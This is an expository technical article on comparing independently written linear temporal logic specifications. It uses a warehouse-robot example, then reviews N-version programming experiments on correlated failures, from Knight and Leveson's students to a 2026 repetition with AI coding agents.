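# Independently written specifications and the errors their authors share

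## Requirements, specifications and writing the same one twice

A formal specification states what a system must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers use specifications to verify programs, to generate programs automatically and to give robots their tasks. All of these uses depend on the specification being right. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Little Tricky Logic* that when people misunderstand a property they have written, nothing catches the mistake, because the tool applies the property as written, whether or not it describes the behaviour they wanted.

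One proposed defence is to have two or more people, teams or AI models formalize the same requirement without seeing each other's work. Someone then compares the results and refers any disagreement to a person who knows what the system is for. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers have relied on redundancy for decades. Its weakness is that if all the authors make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

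### From intent to program

*Intent* is what the people who commission a system want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *requirement* states part of that intent in ordinary language. A *specification* restates the requirement precisely, usually in a formal language, so that a machine can check it. A *program* implements the specification.

A warehouse operator who keeps finding robots stranded in the aisles with flat batteries might want to prevent this. That wish is the intent. The operator might express it as "the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full". Prasad, Greenman and colleagues use this sentence in *Eventually, Understanding* to show how ambiguous the word "until" can be. A logical formula for the sentence is the specification, and the code in the robot's controller is the program.

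An error can enter at each step down. The operator may leave something out when turning the intent into a requirement. For example, the robot should presumably leave the dock with whatever charge it has if the building catches fire, but the requirement makes no exception for this.

An author may mistranslate a requirement when writing the specification. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists the errors language models made when turning requirements into formulas. Among the failed translations, 32 omitted one or more phrases of the requirement, 29 formulated a basic statement wrongly, 18 lacked a temporal operator that the evaluators expected, and 23 could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Some formulas had several of these errors.

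A programmer may make an ordinary coding mistake when turning a specification into a program. Formal verification deals with this last step by proving that the program meets its specification. The proof takes the specification as given, so it cannot show that the specification is right.

The system's surroundings are another source of trouble. In Zave's *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, an account of work with Michael Jackson, requirements concern only the environment, and domain knowledge is a separate kind of description from both requirements and specifications. The operator's sentence is about a battery, but the controller has only a gauge reading, and connecting the two requires a fact about gauges. If the gauge reads too high in cold weather, the program can satisfy a formula about the gauge while the robot drives off half charged.

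Here, an *authoring error* is a difference between what a specification requires and what its commissioners intended. An author who faithfully translates a faulty requirement therefore still produces an authoring error. Such errors are hard to detect because they depend on what the commissioners intended. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls validating specifications the central bottleneck in making AI-written code reliable, because only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. Prasad and colleagues quote the computer scientist Alan Perlis on the same difficulty: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means."

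In 2018 a DeepMind team drew a similar distinction, Analytics India Magazine reported, between the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the blueprint they actually use) and the revealed specification (the behaviour that results). This scheme has no separate category for the ordinary-language sentence an author works from, which matters a great deal when several authors work from the same sentence.

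### The operators of linear temporal logic

Many of the specifications that researchers have compared are written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs. An LTL formula describes behaviour over time. It accepts a *trace*, which is a sequence of system states, if it is true of that trace, and rejects it otherwise.

Traces are infinite, so Greenman and colleagues write each one as a short list of states, the last of which repeats forever. The table below does the same. Each pair of braces lists what is true in one state. `on` stands for "the motor is on" and `dest` for "the robot is at its destination".

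| Formula | What it requires | A trace it accepts | A trace it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G on` (always) | The motor is on in every state | `{on} {on} {on}` | `{on} {} {on}` |
| `F dest` (eventually) | The robot is at its destination in at least one state | `{on} {on} {dest}` | `{on} {on} {on}` |
| `X on` (next) | The motor is on in the state after the first | `{} {on} {}` | `{on} {} {on}` |
| `on U dest` (strong until) | The robot is at its destination in some state, and the motor is on in every state before it | `{on} {on} {dest}` | `{on} {on} {on}` |
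| `on W dest` (weak until) | Either `on U dest` is true, or the motor is on in every state | `{on} {on} {on}` | `{on} {} {dest}` |

The two "until" operators are defined on a trace whose states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula `p U q` is true of the trace if `q` holds in some state *i* and `p` holds in every state *k* with 0 ≤ *k* < *i*. The formula `p W q` is shorthand for `(p U q) or G p`.

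If `q` already holds in state 0, there are no earlier states, so both formulas are true whatever happens to `p`. Neither operator requires `p` to stop when `q` begins, so `on U dest` also accepts `{on} {on, dest}`, in which the motor keeps running after arrival. Authors combine the operators with each other and with the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies". For instance, `G(F dest)` requires that, at every state, the robot is at its destination then or later.

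### One sentence, three formulas

Suppose three authors receive the operator's sentence about the dock and the battery. They are *isolated authors*, meaning they work from the same requirement without communicating. All three use `leave` for "the robot drives off the dock in this state" and `full` for "the battery is full in this state".

Author A writes `(not leave) U full`, which means that the battery is full in some state and the robot does not leave in any earlier state.

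Author B writes `(not leave) W full`, which means that either the battery is full in some state and the robot does not leave in any earlier state, or the robot never leaves.

Author C writes `G(leave implies full)`. In words: in every state in which the robot leaves, the battery is full in that same state.

A colleague who reviewed any one of these formulas alone might well approve it. Even the choice of basic statements, which is the same for all three authors here, greatly affects what a formula requires. If Author C had taken `leave` to mean "the robot is away from the dock", the same formula would require a full battery for the whole of every trip, which almost no robot could manage.

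Once two LTL formulas are finished, software can determine whether they accept exactly the same traces. Spot, the open-source toolset that Duret-Lutz (2026) presents in *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, does this and, if the formulas differ, returns a *distinguishing trace*, which one formula accepts and the other rejects. The operator then decides whether the robot may behave as the trace shows. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) relies on this property.

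The operator does not need to read logic to do this. The question is about a robot and a battery, so the operator is the right person to ask.

If the formulas accept the same traces, however, nobody asks the operator anything. The authors may all be right, or they may all have made the same authoring error, called a *shared error*. The comparison gives the same result in both cases.

### Voting and comparison

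Repeating work to catch mistakes is older than the electronic computer. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the suggestion to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same computation to separate computers, who were then people. Lardner thought the check would be even stronger if they used different methods.

Hardware engineers later built the principle into machines. Three copies of a circuit do the same job, and a voter passes on the majority output, so the system survives if one copy breaks down. This works well against physical faults, which tend to strike one copy at a time. It does nothing against design mistakes, because every copy contains them. Software faults are all design mistakes, so every copy of a program has the same faults.

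Avizienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, began looking for a software equivalent in 1975. They first called it "redundant programming" and renamed it *N-version programming* within about two years. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, specifies at least three versions in its vocabulary and treats the whole unit as failed if there is no majority.

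Voting lets a system keep running when one version of three computes a wrong value, because the other two outvote it. But the fault remains in that version, hidden from the people who depend on the system, and will produce the same wrong value whenever the same circumstances recur.

With only two versions there is no majority, so a disagreement can only show that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control disconnected itself if the outputs of its two programs differed by more than a set threshold, and backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signal lights red. Both designs depend on a safe state to fall back on.

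Comparing specifications exposes disagreements before the system is in use. Two authors and a competent judge are enough to find the fault and remove it. A project could also put specifications to a vote, but it would then discard the disagreements it had worked to produce.

Writing a specification twice to find faults is not a new idea. Knight and Leveson report that Ramamoorthy and colleagues wrote two independent specifications in a formal language, compared them mathematically, and repaired the faults they found before any programming began. Avizienis later proposed that two authors write specifications in two different formal languages and compare them, and expected this to make specifications more dependable than was then possible.

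N-version programming gave Avizienis a reason to consider using more than one specification. The teams normally all start from the same one, and an ambiguity or omission in it can lead them to introduce related faults. A voter cannot correct the result when most of the versions are wrong in the same way.

### Isolated authors and independent failures

Writers on redundancy use the word "independent" for two properties, and much of the disagreement about what redundancy can achieve comes from mixing them up. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) observe that only the statistical sense of the word has a formal definition.

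Isolation describes how the authors worked. Avizienis set strict rules for it. Programming teams could not communicate directly, and they sent all their questions in writing to a coordinating team, which kept the records. The rules were meant to prevent what Avizienis called "fault leaks", such as casual conversations and shared flaws in manuals or training. A project can check from its records whether the teams followed the rules on communication. Some failures of isolation are obvious. Knight and Leveson note that in one earlier experiment the same person wrote all the specifications, in three different languages, so they were independent only in syntax.

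*Failure independence* is a property of the results. Two versions fail independently if the failure of one on a random input does not change the chance that the other fails on it:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, both fail on one in 1,000, and the second version adds nothing. The randomness comes from the inputs. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time, but nobody can predict which inputs will come up in use.

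The definition also applies to specifications, with traces in place of inputs. An author fails on a trace if their formula accepts behaviour that the commissioners wanted to exclude, or rejects behaviour that they wanted to allow.

Isolating people from one another may make it more plausible that their failures are independent, but it cannot guarantee it. Two people who have never met can misread the same difficult sentence in the same way. Knight and Leveson found that programs written by isolated programmers failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports the same result with AI agents as the programmers.

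Comparing two specifications can still be useful when their authors' failures are not independent. Suppose one author is wrong about a hundred kinds of trace, and a second author makes the same errors on ninety-nine of them but gets the last one right. The specifications disagree about that last kind, so the commissioners can correct it. The other ninety-nine errors stay in both specifications unless the conversation about the hundredth brings them up. The value of a second author therefore depends on how much the two authors' errors overlap, which isolation alone does not determine.

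## Comparing two specifications and finding where they differ

Software can determine with certainty whether two authors' LTL formulas differ in meaning. Testing two programs against each other cannot rule out a difference, because nobody can run them on every possible input.

### How the check works

Two LTL formulas, φ and ψ, are *equivalent* if they accept exactly the same traces. To check this, the software tests whether `φ and not ψ` and `ψ and not φ` are each *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one trace makes the formula true. If neither is satisfiable, φ and ψ are equivalent. If only `ψ and not φ` is satisfiable, ψ accepts every trace that φ accepts and others too, so φ implies ψ and is stricter.

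The test relies on a *Büchi automaton*, a diagram with finitely many nodes and arrows between them. At least one node is a starting point, and some are "accepting". Each arrow has a label that describes one state of a trace, such as "the battery is full". The automaton reads a trace one state at a time, each time following an arrow whose label fits the state. It accepts the trace if some route fits the whole trace and passes through accepting nodes infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. *Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (2026) credits this result to Vardi and Wolper.

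Because the diagram is finite, a route can pass through accepting nodes infinitely often only by returning to one of them. The software therefore looks for an accepting node that lies on a loop and is reachable from a starting point. If it finds one, the labels on the way to the loop, followed by the labels around the loop repeated forever, form a distinguishing trace. If there is no such node, no trace satisfies the formula.

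Take Author A's formula from the warehouse example, `(not leave) U full`, and Author C's, `G(leave implies full)`. The combination `A and not C` is true if the battery fills at some point, the robot does not leave before then, and the robot at some point leaves without a full battery. Its automaton needs three nodes:

- *Waiting* is the starting point. The automaton stays there while the battery is not full and the robot does not leave, and moves on when the battery is full. If the robot leaves too early, no arrow fits and the automaton rejects the trace.
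- *Charged once* comes next. The automaton stays there until the robot leaves without a full battery.
- *Left flat* is the only accepting node. It has an arrow back to itself that fits any state.

The arrow from *Left flat* to itself is the loop. The shortest route to it gives the trace `{full} {leave} {}`, which A accepts and C rejects.

The check can be slow in the worst case, because searching an automaton takes time proportional to its size, and the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, according to *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015). LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Comparing two formulas is no easier, since a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to "false".

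The exponential growth comes from the length of the formulas, and people usually write short formulas for single requirements. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* tested a learner on 36 target formulas of two to seven symbols, in a variant of LTL for finite traces. The worst case is doubly exponential, but capping each search at 100,000 combined states did not change any final result.

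Automatic comparison can also work for longer requirements. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, had language models formalize 108 sections of the Virginia driving code, averaging 273 words each, and compared the candidate formulas automatically. The process settled on a formula for 107 of the sections.

### The three dock formulas compared

Author B's formula, `(not leave) W full`, is the most permissive of the three. A implies B because weak until holds whenever strong until does. C also implies B. B accepts every trace in which the robot never leaves, and if the robot does leave, C requires a full battery at the first departure, which is enough to satisfy B.

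A and C are incomparable, since each accepts a trace that the other rejects:

| What happens | Trace | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery never fills and the robot never leaves | `{} {} {}` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| The battery fills and drains, and then the robot leaves | `{full} {} {leave} {}` | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The operator must now decide whether a robot with a broken charger may sit on the dock forever, and whether a robot may leave with a flat battery because the battery was full at some earlier time.

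If the operator allows both the idle robot and the flat departure, only B fits. If the operator allows only the idle robot, only C fits, and if the operator allows only the flat departure, only A fits. If the operator allows neither, all three authors are wrong, and a formula that none of them wrote, `(F full) and G(leave implies full)`, fits the answers. Comparison can expose errors in every specification if the authors are wrong about different traces. A formula that fits may still be wrong, because it has only matched the operator's judgement on two traces.

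A and B disagree on only one trace over these two propositions, in which the battery is never full and the robot never leaves. If the battery fills at any point and the robot never leaves, both formulas accept the trace. A test that generated states at random, with a fixed nonzero probability of a full battery in each, would have zero probability of producing the infinite trace where they disagree. Ruling out disagreements therefore requires a complete search, although sampling can find some of them.

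### What the authors must have in common

Two formulas can be compared only if their basic statements mean the same thing. If Author C had used `away`, meaning "the robot is away from the dock", the software would treat `away` and `leave` as unrelated. Someone would first have to define `leave` in terms of `away`, for example as `G(leave iff (not away and X away))`, and compare the formulas only on traces that satisfy this definition.

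Projects usually avoid this by fixing the vocabulary in advance. In NeuroSTAR, a formula may use only propositions from a given list, and if a language model writes a formula containing any other proposition, it has to repair the formula. The driving code had no such list, so Saha and colleagues had one model compile 352 propositions from the text of the laws.

A common vocabulary removes some of the independence the project wanted, because whoever writes the list decides what every author can distinguish. If `full` is the only statement about the battery, no author can write that 80 per cent is enough for a short trip. Knight and Leveson describe a similar constraint on N-version programs, which need a common requirements document and further coordination if they send data to a voter.

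Authors must also agree on whether traces end. Saha and colleagues give a formula that is true on an infinite trace when a statement holds at every other step. The same formula is never true on a finite trace, because it always requires another step.

Some distinguishing traces are physically impossible. In `{full} {leave} {}`, the battery stops being full in the same state in which the robot drives off, and an operator asked about this trace might dismiss the question as silly. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications* models the environment and searches only the traces that the model allows. Formulas that differ only on traces the model excludes count as equivalent in that environment. After ten initial traces, the learner needed an average of 6.2 further answers when any trace was possible and 2.5 within an environment, but the target formulas differed between the two cases.

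An error in the environment model can then also affect every specification. Suppose the model assumes that a docked battery stays full once charged, when the warehouse's old batteries lose charge overnight. The comparison would no longer include the case in the table where a robot leaves with a flat battery. B and C would still differ over a robot that returns from one trip and leaves on another without recharging, but the operator would not learn about the overnight problem.

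### Judging a disagreement

Whoever judges a distinguishing trace can make mistakes too, and a wrong answer could eliminate the correct formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications*, the user of a delivery robot sees an execution in which the robot picks up twice before delivering once. If the user rejects it, that eliminates a formula that required only a later delivery after each pickup. The experiments do not measure this risk, because their simulated user always answered according to the target formula.

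NeuroSTAR asks a language model to judge whether traces on which the candidate formulas disagree fit the requirement, then uses the answers to have the formulas rewritten. Saha and colleagues argue that judging one concrete trace is easier for a model than writing a whole formula. In their benchmark tests, however, the judge was Kimi K2.5, which also wrote two of the four candidates. If it misread a requirement, the same error could affect both the formulas it wrote and its judgments.

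The requirement may not settle which reading is correct. One benchmark sentence tells a robot to go first to one place, then proceed to another and stay there. The benchmark's reference formula allows the robot to pass through the second place before it reaches the first, while Saha and colleagues think that "first" rules this out. The person who commissioned the robot can decide which reading to use, but a judge who has only the sentence must guess.

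Two specifications can also disagree without either being wrong. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, discusses this for programs as the *consistent comparison problem*, which Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described in 1989. Calculations of limited precision can have several acceptable answers, so two correct programs may make incompatible decisions. On a railway, stopping either of two trains to let the other pass may be equally acceptable, but the programs must agree on which one to stop. Voting on each signal separately is not enough, because the signals must be consistent with each other.

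Bishop's remedy is to have the programs vote at every key decision point. This constrains how teams design their programs and could make the designs more alike. In some applications the problem hardly matters. For example, when a reactor is at its shutdown limit, either decision is acceptable, and a small discrepancy only causes a short delay.

LTL formulas involve no rounding, but the definitions of their propositions can. If one author counts a battery as full at 95 per cent and another at 99, their specifications differ on every departure at 97. The operator may not care, so commissioners need a way to answer "either is fine", and the project needs a record of that answer so that nobody later treats the difference as a fault.

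### Why disagreements need investigation

In *Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process Control Software*, Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues (1981) independently developed two formal specifications for pilot software with typical features of nuclear plant protection systems. They checked the specifications against the functional requirements and for internal consistency, then compared the two by *symbolic execution*, which uses symbols in place of particular input values so that one run covers all the inputs that follow the same path.

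The case shows that the method was workable in 1981, but Knight and Leveson do not say how many faults the comparison exposed. The team then wrote two programs and took their output as correct whenever the two agreed. Knight and Leveson point out that this check would not necessarily have revealed errors common to both programs.

There are better figures for programs. In *back-to-back testing*, engineers run separately written versions on the same inputs and look for differences in the output. Bishop reviews three studies:

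| Programs | Faults found | What counted as finding a fault |
|---|---|---|
| PODS, a reactor protection system | 31 of 33 | Any discrepancy led to an analysis of all three programs |
| Launch Interceptor, a missile defence problem | 18 of 27 | A correct majority had to outvote the faulty program |
| A different program, in an earlier study | 123 of 270 | A correct majority had to outvote the faulty program |

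The voting rule may account for part of the gap. If two of three programs share a fault, they outvote the correct program and the fault goes unnoticed. If all three have different faults and give different answers, there is no majority. An engineer who analyses every discrepancy could find the faults in both cases.

But the studies differed in other ways. The PODS team retested its programs after removing each fault, which helped to reveal faults that the removed ones had masked. The studies also used different programs, and experienced programmers in three countries wrote the original PODS versions, while students wrote the Launch Interceptor ones. Bishop says only that the differences in procedure might partly explain the results. No study in the review changed only the voting rule.

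In both voting studies, back-to-back testing found as many faults as the alternatives, so the studies do not show that it is a poor method. For the Launch Interceptor programs, the alternatives also took more work.

These totals count only the faults that somebody found. A fault that every version contained and no other check revealed would be missing from both numbers. This nearly happened in PODS, where the original programs were considered "perfect" until testing them against the new versions uncovered a shared fault caused by a faulty acceptance test.

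Voting would also have been a mistake at the warehouse. A majority vote of the three dock formulas on every trace would give exactly B, since B accepts any trace that A or C accepts. An operator who wants robots to leave only with a full battery needs C, which is outvoted two to one on the flat departure. Asking the operator about that one trace would have eliminated both A and B.

NeuroSTAR can miss the same kind of error, even though it consults a judge. For each candidate, it selects traces that only this candidate accepts and traces that this candidate rejects but at least one other accepts. With the three dock formulas, the judge would see the flat departure only as a trace that C might have wrongly rejected. A judge who wanted C would answer that C was right. But the models that wrote A and B would not be told to exclude the trace, because both formulas accept it and so it is not unique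 to either. Each model is given all the candidate formulas and might detect the problem unprompted. Comparing the formulas in pairs and applying every verdict to every formula would fix this.

### Errors that comparison cannot expose

A formula either accepts or rejects a trace, and only one of those results is wrong for any given trace. If two authors are both wrong about a trace, their formulas must therefore agree on it. When the intent determines whether each trace should be accepted, the distinguishing traces are exactly those that one author gets right and the other gets wrong.

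Two programs that calculate numbers can both be wrong and still produce different values, which reveals a fault. In the Launch Interceptor experiment, Knight and Leveson compared 241 results for each test, although the only true output was a single decision on whether to launch. Bishop likewise expects back-to-back testing to work better when engineers can compare intermediate calculations. Specification writers could do something similar by formalizing each clause of a requirement separately, but they would first have to agree on how to divide the requirement into clauses.

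The dock formulas all accept `{full} {full} {full}`, in which the robot charges its battery and then never leaves. The operator presumably bought the robot to move goods and may have assumed it would leave once charged. None of the formulas requires this, so comparing them would not show that the requirement might be missing.

For traces drawn at random from those that come up in use, the rate of disagreement is:

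P(disagree) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − 2 × P(A and B both fail)

The rate of disagreement alone does not distinguish an accurate pair of specifications from an inaccurate one. Suppose two authors are each wrong on 1 per cent of traces and never on the same one, so they disagree on 2 per cent. Two other authors are each wrong on 10 per cent of traces, including 9 per cent where they make the same error, so they also disagree on 2 per cent.

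The overlap between two authors' errors depends partly on the direction of those errors. If one author only ever rejects behaviour that the commissioners want, and the other only ever accepts behaviour that they don't want, the two can never be wrong about the same trace, so comparing their specifications exposes every error either makes. Bishop reports an analogous effect in a follow-up to PODS, where a fault in one program always produced a 1 and a fault in the matching part of another always produced a 0, so the two never failed together. Nobody can rely on this effect without already knowing which way each author tends to err.

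Saha and colleagues acknowledge that all their models may produce the same wrong formula. NeuroSTAR still stops when the candidates are equivalent, because in their tests the models were much more likely to be right together than wrong together. The driving code had no reference formulas, so they used human raters to check the results. Of the 107 formulas the system settled on, one was trivially true and therefore ruled out nothing. For each of the other 106, the raters examined one trace that the formula rejected and judged whether it broke the law. They confirmed that it did in 89 cases. The raters were told to say yes only if they were sure, so the remaining 17 formulas may not all be wrong. But once the candidates agreed, comparing them further would not have singled out those 17.

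## Do separately written programs fail independently?

Most experiments on how much two authors' errors overlap have used programs instead of specifications. The best known is by Knight and Leveson, and Ron and colleagues repeated it with AI agents in 2026.

### The Launch Interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson gave the same requirements document to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and they emailed their questions. They could consult any textbook, since two companies might also happen to use the same one.

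Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program was given a different set, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. All 27 programs then ran on a million random cases. A program failed on a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already undergone several million tests in an earlier experiment. Each case represents an unusual event on the radar. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

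The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. The worst failed on just under 1 per cent.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and worked out how often two or more programs would fail together by chance:

P(none fails) = P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

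P(two or more fail) = P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With *n* test cases, chance predicts *n*P₂₊ coincident failures. If K is the number that actually occurred, the statistic

z = (K − *n*P₂₊) / √(*n*P₂₊(1 − P₂₊))

measures the excess in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99 per cent level. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, which gave z = 100.51. That corresponds to an expected count of about 126, so coincident failures were ten times as common as chance predicts.

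The excess is far larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, whereas fewer than one such case in the million would be expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so bad habits that students picked up from the same teachers can't be the whole explanation. One Virginia program failed 71 times, and two Irvine programs also failed on every one of those inputs.

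### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. They describe two of these shared faults.

Some of the launch conditions require a program to compare angles. Four students compared the cosines of the angles instead. This works in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a supplied function that compared numbers only to limited precision, and cosines barely change near 0 and 180 degrees. For example, the cosines of 0.05 and 0.1 degrees both round to 1.00000 at five decimal places.

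Another condition depends on whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The points are on a line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case, where the point at which the angle is measured lies between the other two.

Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same cases. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail. By contrast, forgetting the 180-degree case made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

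Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the requirements document. An earlier project had run into ambiguities in the document, and they had rewritten it with that experience in mind. They attributed the cosine fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the 180-degree fault to a poor grasp of geometry.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but also that apparently different errors could produce correlated failures. Certain inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution, so two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. The study concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce such faults.

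### The dispute over method

Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming, disputed the result. He and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson had measured only their own "casual programming process". In their view, 200 acceptance tests were too few, the problem was too small, and a class project lacked the discipline of the method developed at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They pointed to a UCLA flight-control experiment with six programs, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

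In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA figure counts identical faults, while independence concerns failures on the same input. UCLA had published no failure rates for those programs, so nobody could tell whether they failed independently. The larger UCLA problem may also have left programmers less freedom, because its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, while the Launch Interceptor specification stated only what the program had to do. Both experiments had the same rules for isolating programmers, and some of Knight and Leveson's programmers were 3,000 miles apart. The program written by one Irvine participant with more than ten years' professional experience had faults that caused failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had no such experience.

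Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a second experiment, sponsored by NASA. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes twenty versions of an aerospace program, which sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. Kelly was a member of the team, and the development method was close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA programs did not fail independently either.

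But the critics were right that method matters. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* analysed twenty programs from a multiversion experiment and found 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12 per cent were positively correlated. Shared faults affected as many as 14 programs, but most were trivial, and proper testing caught them easily.

Lyu later helped repeat the NASA experiment in Hong Kong, with 34 teams of undergraduates and a corrected version of the specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, reports that only four of the 34 programs ever failed when run on 100,000 random cases. Two pairs of programs failed together, on 25 and 32 cases. Given the programs' failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 8 and 37 coincident failures in those pairs, and about 17 in a third pair that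 never failed together. The total was 57 coincident failures against about 63 expected, so by Knight and Leveson's test these programs give no reason to reject independence.

This is the best result for the critics, but it rests on four programs, one of which was so poor that its authors had hard-coded an answer for a particular test. It is also better evidence about testing than about the authors, who had made many of the same mistakes. Before the random cases, every program went through the same acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, which exposed these shared faults so that they could be removed. Thirteen of the 34 programs had a wrong display setting, and four teams had forgotten to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, a step that 11 NASA teams had missed 17 years earlier.

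A specification author can adopt this remedy only with test cases whose right answers are known. Programmers can derive those answers from the specification, but a specification author has to get them from the people who commissioned the work.

### The repetition with AI agents

Ron and colleagues replaced the students with coding agents. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run programs. They paired each of 23 models with one of five harnesses and asked each pair for a program in each of three languages, Python, Rust and Pascal, which made 69 combinations. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Every agent received Knight and Leveson's requirements document word for word, with fifteen examples and the comparison function.

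Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Among the rest, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave a wrong output. The 48 programs then ran on a million random cases.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, compared with 6 of the students' 27. But the failures that remained were not independent. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when independence predicts 115 (z = 29.2). Failures were not independent within any single language either. Each of the three languages had exactly 419 coincident failures, which suggests that programs in every language were failing on the same inputs.

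Most of the errors came from two of the fifteen conditions, which ask whether three of the radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct check is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many agents instead computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle larger than 90 degrees, and in a flat triangle they can be very different. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

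Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is hard to accept for the circle conditions, which are clear but for which the agents used the wrong geometry. It is more plausible for a smaller fault involving angles, because the specification leaves open whether a program should measure the angle itself or the complementary one, and the two choices give different results when the comparison has limited precision. The students' cosine fault arose from the same comparison function four decades earlier.

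Changing the tools did not remove the overlap. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That number is possible only if sixteen of the programs have identical failures. The matching pairs included programs in different languages and from different harnesses.

### What a majority vote gains

Programs that fail together more often than independence would predict can still be more reliable in combination than alone. All three experiments measured this by taking majority votes of three programs. The table gives the average number of failures per million inputs, and the last column shows what that number would be for the vote if the programs failed independently.

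| Experiment | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, students | 700 | 40 | 1 |
| NASA, four universities | 6,000 | 200 | not known |
| Ron and colleagues, AI agents | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

The last column is calculated from the number of coincident failures expected if the programs fail independently. For example, 48 programs form 1,128 pairs. If 115 coincident failures are expected among those pairs, that is about 0.1 per pair, or about 0.3 for a group of three programs, which contains three pairs.

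Voting made the student programs about 17 times as reliable on average, the NASA programs about 30 times, and the agents' programs only three times. Any of these gains would help a team that just wants fewer failures. But multiplying the individual failure rates to prove a system safe would have given a result that was wrong by a factor of about 40 for the students' programs and about 400 for the agents'.

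Testing cannot support such a proof when the required failure rate is extremely low. American regulators in effect allow critical aircraft systems no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

Comparisons with the average program also overstate the benefit of voting. In both Launch Interceptor experiments, a single bad program caused more than half of all the failures, which raised the average, but any two better programs will outvote it. The other 26 student programs averaged about 360 failures each, which is still nine times the figure for a majority of three. The other 47 agent programs averaged about 173, not far above the 131 for a majority of three.

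The agents gained so little because sixteen of the programs had identical failures. About a quarter of all possible groups of three contain at least two of these sixteen, enough to outvote a correct third program. The worst groups failed 419 times, more often than most of the single programs.

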